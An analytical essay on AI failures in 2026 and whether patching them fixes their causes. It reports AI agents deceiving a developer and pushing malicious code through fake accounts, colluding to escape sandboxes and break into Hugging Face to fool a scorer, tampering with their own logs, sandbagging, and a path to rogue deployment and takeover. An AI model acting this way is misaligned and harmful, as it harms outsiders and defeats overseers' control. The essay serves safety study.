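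In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of failure is more common. They divided models' errors into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes. Suppose a hospital needs 100 boxes of a drug. One AI agent always orders 120, while another orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half. Each is wrong by 20 boxes every time, so both have an average squared error of 400. The first agent's error is all bias, while the second's is all variance because its orders average 100.

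The hospital could catch the second agent by giving it the same job five times, since there is a 94 percent chance that at least two of the orders would differ. It would learn nothing by repeating the job with the first agent, which would order 120 every time.

The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually giving them each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions taking longer doesn't fully explain this, because even on the same question, attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were less consistent than shorter ones, although about as accurate.

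In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal.

This gives some hope that failures will stay visible, but the models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and the experiments measured wrong answers rather than attempts to hide anything. A model that gives haphazard answers to hard science questions might still consistently avoid its overseers. Astra's weaker work on safety research is one sign that a more capable model can fail in a consistent direction, though nobody yet knows why. Even when variance accounts for most of a model's errors, a few consistent ones can do most of the harm, and rerunning the task won't expose them.

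## Whether fixing small failures fixes their cause

Developers who notice an AI system misbehaving usually retrain it until the misbehaviour stops. In 2021, Sammy Martin thought the success of this approach depended on patchability, and he described three worlds with different levels of it.

### Martin's three worlds

In one scenario, patches always work, so people can keep noticing and correcting each fault until they have very powerful AI that is safe.

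In another scenario, accidents keep happening however much anyone adjusts the training or adds cameras. Martin hopes that so many accidents would persuade people to slow down until they had a real solution.

He worries most about a world where patches work at first and later fail. Developers successfully correct weak systems, so people trust AI more, deploy more of it and let it make more decisions. Later systems are too capable to correct in this way, and by then they control a great deal. Christiano's factory owner, who penalises every fraud that comes to light, is in this situation.

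Skilful patching that leaves the cause in place can even make things worse. Clarke and Martin point out that it delays the failure until systems are more powerful and allows more time for systems with their own goals to emerge in training. Clumsy patching leads to a series of worsening disasters, which might at least prompt an international halt to AI development.

Patching can fail even if no system deceives anyone. In Martin's story "Automated War", countries let AI run their drones and weapons factories. Each system faithfully serves its own country, but the systems are bad at predicting one another and at judging who would win a fight. These weaknesses cause no trouble in testing or soon after deployment, so there is nothing to patch. They become obvious only when the systems are acting largely on their own and have committed to wars.

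### Why early success is dangerous

A rough way to compare the three worlds is to multiply the chance that patches fail once AI is highly capable by the chance that people are still deploying it then. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| World | Chance that patches fail at high capability | Chance that deployment continues | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches always work | 0.05 | 0.95 | about 0.05 |
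| Patches never work | 0.95 | 0.15 | about 0.14 |
| Patches work until they stop working | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Patches are more likely to fail in the second world than in the third, but the third is more than four times as dangerous because people there have little reason to stop.

This ranking depends heavily on the 0.15 chance that deployment continues in the second world, which assumes that people respond sensibly to accidents they can't prevent. If competitive pressure raised that chance to 0.80, the risk in the second world would be 0.76, the highest of the three. If the chance rose only to about 0.66, the second and third worlds would be equally dangerous. For the third world to be as safe as the second is in the table, the chance that deployment continues there would have to fall from 0.90 to about 0.20, which means people would have to react to a run of successful repairs almost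 as strongly as to a run of disasters.

The same figures show why a successful patch can raise the estimated risk. Someone who considers all three worlds equally likely would put the overall risk at about 27 percent. If a patch then works, that person can rule out the second world, and the average risk of the other two is 34 percent. The estimate rises because people would probably have stopped in the second world. If there were instead a 0.80 chance that people would have kept deploying AI there, a successful patch would lower the estimate from 48 to 34 percent. In both cases, a successful patch on a weak system doesn't help distinguish the two remaining worlds, since such patches work in both.

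In 2021, Martin thought that without new methods we were probably heading for the third of these worlds. The most workable approach he knew of was to reward AI for results that look good to people, as in Christiano's 2021 story. He was less sure about systems that acquire unrelated goals, because nobody knew how common they would be or how capable a system had to be to seem aligned. He also thought the methods that produce the most useful AI might happen to be the easiest to patch.

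### Models that side with their grader

In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well with a grader, usually an automated one. A model that pursues what its developers intended and one that pursues the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

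Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The researchers used training to instil these beliefs because a model might disbelieve a statement in its instructions, or recognise it as a test.

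They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

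The same thing happened with trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though more strongly in some than in others. When the documents instead gave opposing preferences to two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed little.

This could make a fix look more successful than it is. If developers catch such a model lying and penalise it, the model may learn only that graders check for lies in that kind of task. It would then be honest wherever it expected a check and pass every test of the fix. Training it on more examples might not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, leaving nothing to penalise. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well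 when a model was more aware of its graders. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

A model like this belongs in Martin's third world. It needn't be plotting anything, and patches would keep working as long as a competent grader was watching. The experiment doesn't show how common such models are among released models, which do get safety training.

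Training on a wider range of tasks may not solve the problem, because it could favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely on this strategy more as training continues. If a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can raise its score in 1 percent of its training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it. Sincerely trying to do what the developers want also works everywhere, but it scores lower than seeking approval whenever the grader makes a mistake.

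### The attack on a real developer

In late July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve protected data. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts. In 10 of these, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

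In the most serious case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then searched GitHub and found a project that it wrongly connected with its target. It opened an account and proposed a change containing malicious code, a supply-chain attack meant to reach the target through software the target used. It praised the change from a second fake account. When an outside developer warned that the change contained malware, Mythos 5 called this an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no real harm.

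Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no safeguards had attacked real targets. The test conditions explain how Mythos 5 was able to attack a stranger, but they don't show whether it would have stopped if it had known the target was real.

AISI investigated this by replaying the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

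The additions did not change the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 out of 25 replays. But with only about four additions, it usually said the attack would be harmful and outside the task when the researchers asked it directly.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. The direct order usually worked, although the reasons for it had made no difference. This is worrying for anyone relying on patches, because a new rule can greatly reduce a behaviour without aligning the model's goals with the rule's purpose.

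Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. When asked whether he was real, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in his project in 90 percent of its answers, taking the file as a sign that he was an AI agent planted for the exercise. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to help write code. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and called this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspected that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training process and considered their evidence indirect.

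Anthropic published its own investigation the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the record from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Anthropic agreed that the failures weren't necessarily specific to hacking.

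The company also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may be true of this incident. But when Anthropic analysed one of its own incidents, it found that a monitor reviewing the records would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified, and developers can't patch a failure that their monitor misses.

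### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

AISI tested whether the incident was a one-off by placing eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a clearly defined target. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
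| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The attack rate fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, a single attack in 300 runs, which looks like a very successful repair. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring, because that model mostly held back when it couldn't see how to carry out the attack. The rate then rose to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues think greater ability may be part of the reason. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, though, because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the results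 it was getting were fabricated.

The researchers couldn't be confident that better alignment explained the improvement in Anthropic's models. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of the newer models that attacked less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped.

Both explanations predict the same test result. A model that has learned not to attack strangers won't attack them in a test, and neither will a model that has learned to behave well when someone seems to be checking. The two models would behave differently only when they believed nobody was checking.

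Recognising tests is probably not the whole explanation for Mythos 5.1's attack rate of 0.3 percent. If the model never attacked when it recognised a test, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5 did, about 61 percent of the time, it would have to recognise 99.5 percent of the tests to reach that rate. If it recognised 90 percent of them, its attack rate in the others would be about 3 percent, still a twentyfold improvement on Mythos 5. This reasoning would fail if a suspicion too faint to appear in the model's written reasoning was enough to make it behave.

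Other results suggest that the repair was only partial. When AISI put Mythos 5.1 into the replay of the original incident, with the attack already under way, it often continued, even in circumstances where it said, if asked, that this would harm real people. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in another Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for an earlier Mythos model. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than AISI's 100 challenges suggest. Of the seven models in AISI's main comparison of replays, only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. After reading its reasoning, the researchers thought this might be partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

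### An experiment to separate the two

The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help settle the question. They note that it could also help study other traits that are hard to measure because models recognise tests. Researchers could train two copies of Mythos 5.1 on matching sets of invented documents. One copy would learn that hacking challenges like AISI's are tests of alignment, and the other would learn that they are ordinary, unreviewed work. Both would then attempt the same simulated challenges. The invented attack rates below show what results to expect under each explanation.

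| Explanation for the improvement | Copy that expects a test | Copy that expects ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| A real repair | 1% | 1% |
| Better recognition of tests | 1% | 60% |
| Some of each | 1% | 10% |

The researchers would need to mention tests equally often in both sets of documents. In the o3 experiment, the earlier version broke fewer promises after either set than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The researchers would also have to check that each copy had acquired the intended belief. Otherwise, they would mistake a model that still suspected a test for one that developers had repaired. Running the experiment on Mythos 5 as well would show whether the challenges could still provoke an attack.

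If both copies of Mythos 5.1 rarely attacked, its good behaviour in such challenges wouldn't depend on recognising tests. But AISI's experiments all involved hacking, so it might still behave badly in other kinds of work. In 2025, researchers reported that models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more alignment failures, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. New failures would keep appearing if patches were too narrow, but also if researchers were testing more situations.

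The sharp fall in attacks is evidence against the world where patches never work. The o3 experiment and the replays make the third world more plausible than the first, because they show models responding to what a grader wants or to a direct order while ignoring the reasons behind it. But nobody has yet shown that a patch stopped working because a later model was more capable. To look for that, researchers would have to repeat the two-copy experiment on each new generation of models.

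## What the incidents of 2026 revealed and how people responded

Patching one model provides little evidence about how the next will behave, so a lot depends on how developers and governments respond when a failure is discovered. The fullest test of their response so far began in May 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training started leaving messages for one another. By mid-July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

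### The signs before the attack

OpenAI runs many of its agents in sandboxes that are supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another, but in May the agents could reach a shared store of software packages called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on May 12 needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and started leaving their own. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

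People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem several times over the next two months:

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing this, but the warning went no further |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the store and scanned the network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board, but staff on call advised that the test needn't stop |
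| July 4–7 | Overloaded the store until it went down | Responders discovered the takeover, blocked the route and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. Testing then resumed |
| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and found working login credentials for Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out |
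| July 19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had already gone to the police. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and it said so publicly a day later.

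OpenAI therefore had about six weeks' notice from the first sighting, two weeks from the June alarm and six days from the July investigation. But different people had different pieces of the evidence. The staff on call in June knew about the message board but thought it was part of a hacking test. The leaders who handled the July outage were dealing with a security breach and didn't know that agents were working together.

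The July repair didn't fix the cause. A day after testing resumed, agents had built a new message board by a different method. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board was in use, and its later review found that serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. If somebody had stopped those runs in May, the model might not have learned to communicate this way.

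OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. When it later replayed the attack, newer monitors raised the alarm well before the breach, which showed that the agents had left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning.

### What the agents were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from OpenAI's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent,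 and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. Some tasks may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

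The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts said they had done it to steal the answers, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task without solving it. They had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got the string. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, mostly in small trials aimed at the same scorer.

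OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because the target was a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from copying private data. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a person, and that none did.

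The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. The harm was limited, partly by luck. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, most of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. The investigators think some outside process probably shut them down, but 80,000 Hours says nobody knows why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

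### What the investigators couldn't examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Their agreement covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from its last week. They didn't investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

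They also didn't examine the attack on OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI, agents from a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also gained full control of a research cluster. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls this probably the most alarming part of the episode, partly because no outsider has published an assessment of it.

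The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI, and each return visit led them to revise the report substantially. Patel concludes that a less skilled investigation could easily have missed what had happened.

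Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. But Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly limited each agent to the flaw named in its task, which matters in the argument over whether the agents were only doing as they were told.

### More incidents come to light

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also got into outside systems during tests. Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents by September 9. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

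Anthropic considered the behaviour misaligned because the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour. Semafor contrasts this with the lies Mythos 5 told a software developer in the British government test. Anthropic's four incidents are easier than OpenAI's to blame on the test conditions, since Anthropic had given its models false information about where they were.

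OpenAI's agents had also been using a message board that the company's August reports didn't describe. CBS News reports that outside researchers found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI agents had posted on an obscure German wiki, starting in May. Some of the agents discussed ways to cheat on their tasks and pretended to be an administrator of the site. Anyone could have read these messages for months, but people apparently hadn't recognised what they were.

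OpenAI's new monitors did much better in September, quickly catching a model that had reached the internet. Crosley reports in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* that OpenAI temporarily stopped its most capable models from using tools after an incident on September 20, which may be the same one. The company also disclosed the problems with GPT-6 Astra's safety research and written reasoning.

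These disclosures show that developers often learned of a failure late, from an outsider or from their own archives. They don't show whether misbehaviour was becoming more common, because companies had started searching old records for it and their models could do more damage when a sandbox failed.

### Cotra's case that this may be the last clear warning

OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Cotra went further in a blog post quoted by Platformer, writing that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with AI taking over the company that built it. She was comparing it with typical incidents from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its code would pass. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days on a shared plan.

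She thought another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of themselves that run secretly on the company's computers. She expected the best agents to be capable of this within about six months, by the end of February 2027. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover by then, so she expanded the post to explain that a rogue deployment would be only the first step. The agents would then have to weaken the systems meant to catch them and win over newer models, while the company handed more of its work to AI. They could seize physical power only once governments and armed forces depended on those models.

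The halfway figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring it. She has stronger reasons for thinking that later warnings might be less clear. She told Patel that these agents were in an unusual middle ground, because they were capable enough to do something alarming but made almost no effort to hide it from people. Later agents may pay more attention to human observers, especially if developers train them on human judgements of their work. They may also stop reasoning in readable English, and investigators would then have to rely on another AI's explanation that they couldn't check.

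The public also learned of the July attack only because the agents chose an outside target, which wasn't much use to them. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, Hugging Face would have had nothing to report and outsiders little reason to investigate. A more serious failure could therefore attract less attention.

### The case that the test was badly isolated

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue". In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, she said people were mistaking "faulty reward functions" for autonomy in an AI that was doing its assigned task with the access it had been given. She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes.

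Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026) that OpenAI had removed the safeguards and asked its models to hack, and that they found a different way to do it. She also warned that companies gain policymakers' attention by making dramatic claims about their models. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* blames a chain of poor human decisions. Security researchers cited in Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) described the attack as noisy, old-fashioned and possible to stop.

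The technology writer Jon Stokes found nearly all of it predictable, because developers had trained models to raise a score and the models looked for ways to raise it. He also thought METR's staff had emphasised the kinds of behaviour they already worried about.

Much of this is right about the causes. In its own report, OpenAI blames impossible tasks, an insecure sandbox and training that rewarded cheating. In preliminary experiments, it also found that its ordinary product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Very roughly, that would mean 7 attackers instead of 700, and 7 agents might never have found one another.

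But a faulty reward function is a well-known cause of outer misalignment, so the incident could still be called a warning shot even if Khlaaf's explanation is right. The claim that the agents were simply doing their assigned task is harder to defend, because their instructions restricted them to one flaw in one program. Many noted that they were exceeding those limits, and a few declined to take part. Bogen's description of a contained experiment that people had noticed and caught came before OpenAI's August report, which showed that the company learned of the attack only after it was over.

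Stokes's argument is no more reassuring, because if the behaviour was predictable, OpenAI failed to prevent it even after seeing it in May. The two sides differ most in what they would fix. Better isolation would protect outsiders from the next test, whatever the models had learned, but it wouldn't make the models less likely to cheat when they work outside a sandbox, as more and more of them do.

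### The response inside the companies

In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in advanced AI. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The letter warned that capabilities might soon improve faster than people could understand or control the results. That worry predates the attack, which probably did more to strengthen support for a slowdown than to create it. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, later said that no laboratory had a robust solution and that others should act as if the incident had happened to them.

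Outside pressure helped bring out the details. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information. The next day, the head of Hugging Face asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI had reached its agreement with METR and Redwood by July 29. It published its technical report on August 26, the same day as theirs, although no law required it to reveal so much.

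By then OpenAI had made several expensive changes. It had stopped all use of the main model involved and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and tests that involve tools. After an alarm of the most serious kind, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like that in June might well have stopped the hacking test two weeks before the attack.

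OpenAI is also training its models to report impossible tasks instead of looking for ways around them, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. These changes are meant to address the causes OpenAI identified. The company says it made some of its changes because of the incident and others because of what its upcoming Astra model could do.

The clearest sign that the new standards had consequences came in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up the release because of this misalignment, even though it had rivals close behind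 and no customer had yet been harmed.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Within a week, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game, but he offered to collaborate. The laboratories haven't yet agreed on the limits or on what to measure.

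### Responses that could backfire

Cotra worries about well-meant responses that would make the next failure harder to see. After the incident, some people wanted companies to stop testing their models' hacking abilities. She thinks this would hide the problem, since the models would be just as capable. She also regrets that OpenAI locked away the main model, because researchers could have changed one circumstance at a time to see whether it still attacked.

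Some people in Washington asked her why developers don't simply punish a model for behaving badly. She answers that punishing models for failing impossible tasks was a large part of why they tried so hard to cheat. She warns of a similar mistake with monitors. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 cases of cheating in a training run and developers delete only those 90, the other 10 still earn full reward, so training reinforces the kind of cheating that the monitor misses. This is one way small fixes could remove later warnings, as Christiano feared.

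Cotra would prefer developers to find the tasks that reward cheating, repair or remove them, and perhaps restart training from a point before the cheating began. That costs much more than deleting the cases of cheating they catch. Outsiders also can't tell which approach a company has taken unless it publishes its training methods or lets auditors inspect them, and companies regard those methods as some of their most valuable secrets.

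### Governments and the public

Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had sent legal demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The investigation started in the summer under the agency's existing powers over unfair or deceptive business practices. The incidents clearly became part of the investigation, but the agency's interest in privacy suggests broader concerns.

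The main new state laws were already in progress. California's has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), allows only 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed that law in July, so the Hugging Face incident had little or no time to influence it.

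These laws could still help with the next incident. But a reporting deadline helps only after a company knows that something has happened, and Hugging Face was the first to notice the July attack. The audits might be more useful, because an auditor could ask whether monitors are running on a company's internal tests.

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64 percent of US adults said development was too fast and only 8 percent said it was too slow. Majorities of both parties wanted a slower pace. The poll shows that politicians would have support for restrictions, but one survey taken after the incidents can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

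### Stronger models in November

Companies kept releasing more powerful AI after the incidents. CBS News notes that less than two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced models. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and Epoch AI found that it roughly tied with Fable.

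OpenAI shelved one model in September and released a stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months later. If Astra was better aligned, this is how a safety standard should work. But Astra was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, so people have less reason to trust a good result. So far, slowdowns in the industry have delayed particular models and training runs without visibly slowing overall progress.

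### How the record compares with the predictions

Rohin Shah expected AI to fail in smaller ways before it could cause a catastrophe, and gave a 90 percent chance that an AI would do something comparable to a crime. The July attack fits that description well. He and Evan Hubinger also expected warnings to influence AI companies more than governments, and so far they have. Thomas Larsen's estimate of less than 10 percent for any warning shot now looks too low, unless a warning shot has to cause more damage than this attack did. The attack may also meet Daniel Kokotajlo's original standard for a warning shot, a death or millions of dollars in losses, because the delays to training may well have cost OpenAI millions.

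Nate Soares's prediction that a warning would change little has held up better for governments than for companies. More than four months later, the new rules mostly concern disclosure, and work on the most important ones had already begun before the warning. Four months is too short to judge the prediction conclusively, but governments agreed on the text of their first treaties about four months after Chernobyl. For companies, the prediction looks too pessimistic, since OpenAI paused training and shelved a model.

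The incident most resembles Christiano's story of a factory that colludes with its auditors. Hundreds of agents worked to satisfy a scorer, and there is no sign that they sought power for any other purpose. More worryingly, Christiano claims that penalties for visible cheating will teach later systems to cheat invisibly. The incident doesn't show whether he is right, because OpenAI's new training methods have been in use for only a few months.

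Hubinger's argument that similar systems would act together gained some support. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, and most joined within hours of learning about the attack. But they didn't wait until they could win, as his argument requires, and some copies refused to join. Shah had hoped that one AI might expose another's misbehaviour. The refusals show that copies of a model can disagree, but none of the agents that refused warned a person.

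Marius Hobbhahn's scenario, in which developers dismiss scheming because the models are so good at coding, was too pessimistic about this incident. Developers took it seriously and accepted real delays. The scenario was more accurate about competition, because several companies remained within months of one another and kept releasing stronger systems. After the attack, Hobbhahn told CBS News it was clear evidence that the world doesn't know how to build such agents safely.

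Yudkowsky and Soares expected any early accident to come from a system much weaker than the one that could defeat humanity, and thought people might draw the wrong lesson from it. The 2026 agents fit the first expectation, since they spent days trying to beat a check that didn't exist. The companies mostly concluded that they needed better monitoring, stronger isolation and different training, which is sensible for the agents they have now. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that these measures may not work on AI that people can no longer stop, and nothing that happened in 2026 tests that claim.
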